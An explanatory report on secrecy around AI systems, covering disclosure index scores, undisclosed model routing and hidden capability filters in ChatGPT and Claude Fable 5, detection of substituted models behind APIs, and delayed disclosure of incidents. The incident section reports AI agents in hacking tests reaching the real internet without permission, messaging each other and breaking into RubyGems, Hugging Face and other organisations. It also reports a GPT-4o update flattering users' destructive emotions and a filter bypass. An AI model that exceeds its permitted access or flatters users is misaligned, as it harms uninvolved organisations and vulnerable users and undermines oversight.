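# Effects of AI secrecy on users, national security and international peace

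## What AI secrecy is and who is kept from knowing what

AI secrecy is the deliberate withholding of information about artificial intelligence systems by the companies that build them and the governments that use or regulate them. Companies withhold much of what they know about their most capable systems, including how they trained them and what went wrong in testing. Governments classify some of their uses of AI. Defenders say that if this information were disclosed, competitors would copy the methods and criminals could exploit the findings. Critics answer that secrecy forces people to guess about the systems they depend on and states to guess about the rival systems they fear.

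The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A developer trains such a model on enormous quantities of text and other data rather than writing its behaviour by hand. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. An internal model is one that only its developer can use. Developers can usually use a new model for some time before anyone outside can, and they may decide never to release it. The disclosure lag is the time between a developer reaching a capability and others learning of it. It can end before release, if the developer announces the capability early, or long after, if the developer notices that a released model can do something and doesn't mention it.

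Developers used to disclose more about their models. Meta's 2023 technical report on its first Llama model named the sources of the training data and the share that came from each. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, found no equivalent breakdown in the reports on later Llama models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, attribute the wider decline in disclosure to competition between developers, who became more secretive to gain an advantage and avoid liability.

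### Secrecy, opacity, privacy and lying

A party keeps a secret when it deliberately withholds information that it has and could share. If even the people who built a system cannot explain how it works, the problem is opacity. A developer can print out every weight of its model and still be unable to tell a doctor why the model suggested the wrong dose. Writers on AI policy often call a company "opaque" when it merely publishes little, but the distinction matters in practice because a legislature can order a company to hand over its training records but not to provide an explanation that nobody has. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, defines transparency separately from explainability, which it describes as the ability to give an understandable rationale for a system's outputs.

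Privacy is a person's control over information about themselves, such as their conversations with chatbots. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) compares six US companies' published policies on passing users' conversations to the authorities. US law allows but does not require such disclosure in an emergency, so each company sets its own rule. A company protects a user's privacy when it refuses to hand over a conversation, but it is keeping a secret from users if it will not tell them when it hands conversations over.

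Secrecy also differs from lying, which involves asserting something false. A developer that leaves the cost of training out of its report is keeping a secret, but it would be lying if it printed half the true figure. A developer can also be open about what it withholds. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored companies on 100 points of disclosure, and Anthropic responded on 27 of them that the information was proprietary, so everyone could see where the gaps were. An unannounced model is harder to deal with, because outsiders who do not know it exists have no reason to ask about it.

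Economists and political scientists also use the term "private information" for relevant facts that one party knows and the other does not. The term is unrelated to privacy. When a hospital buys a chatbot, for example, the developer's record of how the chatbot failed in testing is private information until the developer shares it. The developer may be withholding the record on purpose, or the hospital may never have asked for it.

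### What is hidden, and from whom

Secrets about AI differ in their content. Capability secrecy means hiding what a system can do, or that it exists. Technique secrecy means hiding how a system is built: its code, training methods and weights. Conduct secrecy means hiding what people do with AI, such as whether they are still training a system, how they use it, or what incidents it has caused.

Withholding safety test results can keep outsiders from knowing about both a model's capabilities and its developer's conduct. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published the results of its safety tests. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that during those weeks outsiders could not tell whether the model had dangerous capabilities or whether Google had run any safety tests. OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1, which it released without a system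 card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and the risks it found.

Technique secrecy often continues even when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone may download and run an "open-weight" model, but the download does not include the data or procedure used to train it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

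A company can restrict access to a capability without hiding that it exists. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said publicly in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. Most people could not use those capabilities, but a bank or a foreign ministry could read about them and prepare.

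Secrets also differ in whom they are kept from, which may be the system's users, the developer's own government, the general public, an allied state or a rival. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reports that companies increasingly share information in private, and that voluntary commitments and laws increasingly favour private disclosure. Officials may then know more each year while the public knows less. One exception is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. As of March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although small teams of open-source developers had written adequate ones.

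What a company keeps secret and whom it keeps it from are separate questions. OpenAI published results of capability tests for o3, its flagship model of early 2025, but not the size of the training data or how much computing power it used for training. The public therefore knew a good deal about what o3 could do but very little about how it was trained. If OpenAI had explained the training method to US officials in a confidential briefing, the government would have known the method while customers and competitors still did not. OpenAI could also have told the officials about a worrying capability without telling its customers.

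### How much companies disclose

The broadest measure of corporate disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others can build products. The third and most recent edition is from December 2025. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, still reported its scores as current in October 2026.

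Wan and colleagues drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern what went into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself and its release; and 36 concern what happens once people use it. One indicator is whether the company has disclosed how much computing power the final training run used. A company earns one point for each yes. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

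For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM approached 23 companies and scored 13: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents and used an AI agent to find what they had missed. The share of approached companies that submitted a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's results page.

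The average score was 40.69 out of 100, usually quoted as 40, against 58 a year earlier. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. Midjourney and xAI shared the lowest, 14. The averages by subject vary almost as widely:

| Subject | What the indicators ask, for example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | How large is the training data, and in which languages? | 15% |
| Usage data | How much do people use the model, and for what? | 25% |
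| Compute | How much computing power and energy did training take? | 26% |
| Impact | Which products and large customers rely on the model? | 29% |
| Data acquisition | Where did the training data come from? | 31% |
| Risks | What did risk tests before release show? | 32% |
| Capabilities | What did capability tests before release show? | 40% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Does the company report misuse and security incidents? | 43% |
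| Acceptable use policy | What may users not do with the model? | 69% |
| Downstream mitigations | What protections can customers build in? | 75% |

Companies disclose the most about the rules and tools they give to customers, and the least about their own inputs and what happens after release. Disclosure about capabilities falls in between. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. No company disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot rule out that a model had seen some of the answers. Only four companies published results of risk tests at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results more often than risk results because a good capability score helps sell the product, while a reported risk can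 be cited in a lawsuit.

The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the change. Only nine indicators carried over unmodified from 2024, while 55 were new and the rest were reworked, partly because companies could earn points for useless answers, such as stating that their language model was capable of "text generation". The list of companies also changed, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, lowered the mean with an average score of 21.5. For the nine companies in both editions, the published scores imply an average fall of only five or six points, although Mistral lost 37 and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31. Even Mistral's loss is hard to interpret, because the company wrote its own report in 2024, when it could include facts that researchers would not find by searching, and left the job to the researchers in 2025.

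Some companies have still clearly stopped disclosing information they used to share. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information in 2025. To avoid the problem of changing criteria, Islam and Zaman applied the same 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 model releases up to August 2026. Of 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same model family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. All the models they studied have downloadable weights, so the result does not cover closed models such as Claude. Together with the drop in Index scores at seven of nine companies, it suggests a real decline in disclosure, though a much smaller one than the headline number.

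A point in the Index shows that a company made a sufficiently specific statement, but not that the statement is true. A missing point doesn't prove secrecy either, because the company may not have the information. Perhaps no company has properly measured the overlap between test questions and training data, for example, and IBM and Writer said they lack some usage figures because their customers run the models. The team also scored only released models, so a company could earn a high score while holding a far stronger internal model that outsiders had never heard of.

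Google gave unusually specific reasons for withholding information. It argued that a figure for computing power, combined with the model's architecture and a summary of its data, could help competitors reconstruct its approach and help attackers find weaknesses. If every developer reasons this way, secrecy can become an equilibrium, in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. The first to publish would help its rivals and get nothing back, so all withhold information, even if each would accept a rule that bound everyone. The scores are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

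IBM disclosed everything the Index covers on data and computing power. Wan and colleagues take the wide spread of scores as evidence that disclosure is largely a company's own choice. That is only partly convincing, because a company with less of a lead has less to lose by disclosing. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, tiny compared with the cost of frontier models, and the developers whose models probably took the most computing power say the least about it.

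How much a company discloses also varies with its customers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers about 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers 22.5. The groups are small, and Amazon scored 39, well below the other companies that sell mainly to businesses. Still, Wan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: a firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks and asks for assurances before signing a contract, while someone using a chat app has little use for a list of data sources and no contract to negotiate.

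## Users who are not told which system answers them

Someone who uses a chat app may not know which model wrote the answer. A product name such as ChatGPT covers several models and the software around them, and the company can change any of it without changing how the app looks.

A router is a program that reads each message and picks the model that will answer it. A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company places before the user's message. In 2025 the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recount in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). A company can also replace a model's weights under the same name, or quantise them, which means storing them with fewer digits.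 Quantising makes the model cost less to run but sometimes worsens its answers. Filters are separate AI systems that look for risky topics and block the request or pass it to a weaker model.

Some changes are accidents that the company hasn't noticed, so it isn't keeping them secret. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, however, knew about the switching because they had built it themselves.

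### ChatGPT in September 2025

OpenAI had a reason to treat emotional conversations differently. In spring 2025, an update made its GPT-4o model so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The Decoder reports that in an early September blog post, the company described a new kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress".

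On 27 September a user posted on X that messages meant for one model were going to another. The evidence was telemetry, technical data about each exchange, which listed the answering model as "gpt-5-chat-safety". OpenAI had not documented a model of that name. A day later a pseudonymous user published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), which covered 48 exchanges. When the tester wrote "Distil that last reply for me", the chosen model answered. When the tester praised the chatbot, called it by a pet name and then made the same request, the safety model answered. Lex called the evidence irrefutable and concluded that any emotional or personal wording triggered the router. Forty-eight exchanges can't establish that, but they include messages that showed no sign of distress and still went to the safety model.

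Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, responded on X the same day (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system" that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. He said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

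ChatGPT did not tell users it had switched models unless they asked, and paying subscribers could not turn the switching off, as Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Asking was a poor substitute for a notice because the router chose a model for each message. A user who asked which model was active learned which one was handling that question, which may not have been the one that wrote the earlier advice. The Decoder adds that questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness could themselves trigger a switch.

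Many users called the router secret, which is only partly fair because OpenAI had announced weeks earlier that it would route some conversations. But OpenAI had not told users how widely the router would apply, and it did not tell them when the router had acted on a particular message.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new filters for four subjects, but planned to tell users when a filter triggered for only three of them. In its launch post, Anthropic said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train another). It promised that users "will be informed whenever this occurs" and estimated that these filters would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

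Anthropic left the fourth filter out of the launch post and described it in the 319-page system card. It covered requests for help with building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the software that spreads training over many machines. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer the request itself rather than hand it to another model, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a small part of it. In the rest of the passage, quoted by Zvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An affected user would have seen an answer correctly labelled as Fable 5's, without being told that its quality had been deliberately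 reduced.

AI researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). The next day, Anthropic apologised and promised that Opus 4.8 would visibly take over these requests too. It still defended the restriction itself, arguing in part that foreign adversaries could use Claude to improve their own AI chips, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

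According to its own pages, Anthropic promised from the first day to notify users in cases involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. For work on frontier models, it disclosed the policy in a long technical document but planned not to tell users each time it applied the policy. It later reversed that plan. In the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic states that its apps tell the user which model handled the request, and that the developer interface returns a reason when it blocks one. The changelog records the earlier version, but Anthropic replaced the original passage, so readers now depend on copies such as Willison's.

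Anthropic later gave users more than a notice. According to its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app labels each switched answer with the model that wrote it, and users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and they can rephrase the request or send it to a weaker model.

### Whether outsiders can detect a switch

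Most research on detection concerns APIs, which let other companies send requests to a model from their own software and pay by use. Several providers often sell access to the same open-weight model, each at its own address, called an endpoint. A provider can save money by running a cheaper substitute under the advertised name.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. The tester runs the published weights as a reference and sends the same prompts to the reference and the endpoint, about ten times each. A single pair of answers proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. The test therefore takes many pairs of answers to the same prompt and scores each pair by how many positions in the two texts hold the same character. It then computes:

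*gap = average score within the reference's answers + average score within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average score between the two sets*

If the same model wrote both sets of answers, answers match across the sets about as well as within them, and the gap is close to zero. The tester compares the reference with itself many times to learn how large a gap chance alone can produce. An endpoint fails if its gap is larger than nearly all the gaps from those comparisons.

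In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 endpoints, through which nine providers sold four of Meta's Llama models, gave the same output as Meta's own weights. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. The output of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. That doesn't prove that Perplexity ran a different model, since quantisation, hidden watermarks or faulty settings also change the output. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any such change. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers declare this interest in the paper and say the company learned of the work only on publication.

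Honest providers also differ in how much randomness they allow and which default system prompt they add. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested whether audits still work when they allow for these differences. The researchers used cheaper models to answer 10% of the requests in a batch of 200. Adapted versions of Gao's test and another earlier test never detected the substitution. The company's own test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and wrongly flagged no more than 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest endpoints. Because the substitution was simulated, the results don't show how many providers cheat, but they suggest that some of the 11 failures in 2024 came from ordinary differences in settings.

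The evidence of deception is stronger for "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer closed models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the developer does not sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services and audited three in depth. They sent chosen questions to 24 endpoints and compared the answers with those typical of known models. Eleven endpoints failed to match the model they advertised, and three more deviated substantially. This matching is probabilistic, and they don't extend the result to the 14 services they did not audit.

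Other researchers monitor models for changes over time, which requires a cheaper test. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to possible first words of its reply. They found likely changes at several providers, including nine across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and 11 across 71 endpoints at Chutes. Monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, report the probabilities. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues avoided the need for reported probabilities by using prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model is enough to change which word it produces. They tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

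None of these methods would easily have exposed the ChatGPT router or the hidden Fable 5 filter. Both acted on particular topics, which a tester's prompts might never touch, and the Fable 5 filter was meant to affect about one request in 3,300. Outsiders also have no copy of Fable 5's weights to compare against. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can also evade detection, for example by recognising test questions and answering them with the genuine model. Users learned the extent of ChatGPT's routing because the safety model's name appeared in OpenAI's telemetry, and they learned about the Fable 5 filter because Anthropic had written it down.

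### What users lose

People decide how far to rely on an answer partly from what they know about the model, such as its test scores or their past experience with it. A hidden substitution makes that knowledge misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a medical benchmark. The model answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google's official interface, but what was supposedly the same model answered about 37% correctly through the three shadow APIs. Someone who relied on the official score would have trusted answers that were usually wrong.

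The loss is harder to establish when a developer switches between its own models. OpenAI routed users' emotional messages to models it had designed to handle them with extra care, and the switch may have improved the answer for a user in distress. The hidden Fable 5 filter is a clearer case, because Anthropic meant it to make answers less useful. An engineer who received a poor design for a training system could have abandoned a good idea without suspecting that the tool had weakened the answer.

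Users also lose the chance to consent. Subscribers who complained about ChatGPT had picked a model and paid for access to it, and they objected to the switch whether or not the replacement was better. Nobody consents to every software update, and a service that asked each time would be unusable. That is a persuasive reason not to ask about a bug fix, but a weaker one when a company replaces the chosen model in the middle of a personal conversation. Anthropic's later setting shows that a company can offer a choice at that point, although it only lets users decline the weaker model's answer and does not entitle them to the stronger model's.

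Researchers need to know which model they used so that others can repeat their work. Zhang and colleagues found shadow APIs in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. They did not rerun those studies, so nobody knows how many reported results are wrong. In their own safety tests, answers from some shadow endpoints scored nearly twice as harmful as the official model's, while answers from others scored lower. A study that used one of the more harmful endpoints could report a weakness that the official model doesn't have. Researchers who use official access face a milder version of this problem. Providers often sell endpoints tied to a named version, which customers take to mean that the model will stay the same, but most customers have no practical way to check.

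### Whether a notice helps people evade the filter

Anthropic's statement withdrawing the fourth filter, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, explained why the company had hidden it. People can probe a visible safeguard by rephrasing a request until they stop getting notices that the filter was triggered. With a hidden filter, they cannot easily tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. Anthropic argued that it could therefore aim a hidden filter more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few mistakes, whereas a visible one takes time to make robust.

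Filters that notify users still have drawbacks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its cybersecurity filter to catch many requests that are probably harmless, partly so that someone who gets slightly past it still reaches nothing dangerous. Amazon researchers got past the filter in June, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything the bypass made possible. Nothing in its account suggests that the notices helped the researchers.

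A company can tell users that it switched models without revealing what triggered the switch. The notice could name only the model that answered and leave out the filter's rules and thresholds. Someone trying to evade the filter would still learn after each attempt whether it had worked, so a limited notice does not remove the risk entirely. But Anthropic had accepted that risk from the start for cybersecurity and biology, where evasion could help someone attack a power grid or develop a weapon. It is hard to see why requests about training software needed more concealment.

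Companies can also detect probing and make it more expensive. Anthropic keeps traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests, and charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated probing. The evasion argument was weaker still for ChatGPT, because OpenAI offered to tell anyone who asked which model was active.

Notices also help users recognize the filters' mistakes. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and seeing it switch to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer. If Anthropic had hidden the switch, the user could not have known there was a mistake to report.

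### Whether disclosure costs trust

A company might still fear that being frank with users will make them trust it less, and some experiments support this. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged professors, supervisors, investment funds and others who either did or did not admit to using AI in their work. Participants consistently had less trust in those who admitted it. However, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

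These experiments test people and organisations that admit using AI, not AI companies that disclose facts about their systems. A student who learns that a professor graded with AI may feel that the professor skipped part of the job, whereas a ChatGPT user already knows that a machine is answering and would learn only which one. The result about exposure seems more likely to apply to AI companies, since in both the ChatGPT and Fable 5 cases users became angry after discovering the switching. They also objected to the switching itself, so neither case shows how much of the damage came from not telling them.

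In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students whose coursework was marked by other students, with an algorithm adjusting the marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received a short explanation of how it worked. The gain in trust disappeared when the explanation came with the detailed marks behind the grade. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of disclosure did not affect trust.

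## Users and bystanders who are not told about dangers and incidents

A user who knows which model is answering may still not know how often it has harmed people. The developer is much better placed to find out, because it stores the conversations, tests the model before release and receives complaints afterwards. For example, a doctor who sees one patient harmed by a chatbot's advice can't tell whether such advice is rare or common, but the developer can search its stored conversations for similar answers.

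In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The company's own tests had failed to catch the problem, and the publication Transformer suggested that outside experts might have spotted it.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI published a number that only OpenAI could have produced. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society worked out what the share means in people:

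*800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week*

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to both groups, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

The estimate is uncertain because even a good detector raises many false alarms when the sign it looks for is this rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who had no suicidal thoughts, it would flag about 400,000 people by mistake, a third of the total. OpenAI did not publish its actual error rate, but it warned about both false alarms and missed cases, and said that the figures might change materially. The estimate also does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some of these people would have been suicidal anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them.

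Outsiders could not have calculated the figure themselves, because only OpenAI holds the conversations. A survey would have been a poor substitute. Among 10,000 weekly users, it would reach about 15 people in the group, and some of them would not admit it to a stranger. Court cases and news reports reveal individual deaths, but not how many similar conversations ended well. OpenAI could have published the figure without compromising users' privacy, because a percentage does not identify anyone.

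OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after the update, which users would want to know. A 65% cut would leave about one reply in ten faulty if 30% had been faulty before, but only about one in a hundred if 3% had been. OpenAI did publish scores from more than 1,000 test conversations on these subjects, in which the new model met its standards 91% of the time and the previous version 77%. It chose those conversations for their difficulty, so a parent can't use the scores to work out how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

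A year later, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable, and that it has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. No court has found the allegations to be true, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*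 (2026).

These suits depend partly on what OpenAI knew and when. Plaintiffs could cite the October 2025 estimate as evidence that the company knew the scale of the problem from then on, whereas a company that had never made an estimate could plead ignorance. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to discourage such estimates. That would leave users worse off than secrecy does, because not even the company would know the scale of the problem.

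### People who never chose to use the system

In 2026, AI models broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the models or their testing. People who distrust ChatGPT can stop using it, but these organisations had no such choice. Many of the break-ins happened during tests in which a developer measures how well a model can hack a fictional target. Irregular, an outside company, ran several of these tests, and a configuration error left models connected to the real internet.

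The public learned of the incidents one after another. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Meta then confirmed a case, covered in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), after the news site The Information reported it. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google confirmed three more after the Wall Street Journal learned of them.

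Outside researchers exposed two more cases involving OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, by Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, describes an attack on RubyGems, where programmers share code. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how agents filled a dormant German wiki for software developers with thousands of posts.

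The known dates in 2026 are as follows:

| Developer and organisation affected | Event | Developer learned of it | Organisation told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: third parties in a fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | 11 May | – | Not before the researchers' report, by their account | 11 September, by researchers and the press |
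| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | – | – | 4 September, by researchers |
| Google: three companies | May | July | Told, date unclear | 18 September, after a press report |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | Warning signs in late May; incident response on 5 July | – | 21 July |
| Meta: one company | – | – | – | 5 August, after a press report |

The delays have different causes. Anthropic's three incidents went unreported for up to three months because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them. Once Anthropic found them, it began notifying the organisations within three days and told the public within six. Google knew about its incidents in July and told the affected companies, but kept them secret from the public until a newspaper asked, as Willison (2026) points out.

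OpenAI's delays are harder to classify as secrecy. According to OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled the response in July did not know how significant this was. A company can therefore have a warning that has not reached the people who need it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, writes that either OpenAI still could not work out from its records that its agents were responsible, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. He considers both bad, but only the second would count as secrecy.

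Organisations that don't know about a break-in lose time they could use to respond. The first two that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. In the most serious case, the model had obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. A company that doesn't know about such a break-in has no reason to change its passwords or warn its customers. Those customers are bystanders too, and they depend on the company to warn them because Anthropic did not publicly name the organisations. There is a decent reason to withhold the names, since naming a company with weak security could invite other attackers.

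RubyGems noticed the attack at once and closed registration for four days, but did not know who was behind it. Security firms treated the case, which became known as GemStuffer, as an attempt to plant malicious code in software that other people would install. One analyst suspected an AI because of the speed and the file names, but nobody suspected an AI developer, according to Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026). The agents had also tried to exploit a flaw unknown to RubyGems, which fixed it more than two months later. If OpenAI knew about the attempt, a prompt warning could have shortened that time considerably.

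### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Admitting an incident creates evidence for a lawsuit. *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (The News International) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suggested in September 2026 that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in tests that end in hacks. The prospect of liability gives a company a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about those it fails to prevent.

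Developers have also decided for themselves which incidents to report. Google held that its model's break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped after identifying the companies as real. OpenAI described its agents' work on RubyGems as "benign tasks". This describes what the agents were trying to do but omits the four days of closed registrations. After the wiki case, OpenAI conceded that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and said that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for such reports, according to CTech. It promised to publish a framework. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) had already called for binding disclosure obligations in a letter to Meta, and some legislatures have begun to write incident-reporting laws.

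Competition gives companies another reason for secrecy, because incident records can also show how a model works. OpenAI set the terms of the review when it invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued afterwards. The reviewers had only a few days on site.

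Anthropic later gave METR broader terms for its own incidents. METR got an initial eight weeks, with access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to records from outside the period of the break-ins. In a related deal on access to its systems, Anthropic still excluded its models' architectures, or internal designs. This seems to harm the public less than limiting records to a narrow range of dates would, since knowing a model's architecture would tell people little about who was harmed. But some architectures make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and keeping those designs secret is also a safety problem.

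Employees who know about a problem may have signed away the right to discuss it, or may fear for their jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity to be free to criticise the company (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). Later that year he described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI (Fortune, 2024).

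### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The three had also objected inside OpenAI to possible new designs that would make models harder to understand or control. Current models write out much of their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI's researchers had used this written reasoning to investigate the breach.

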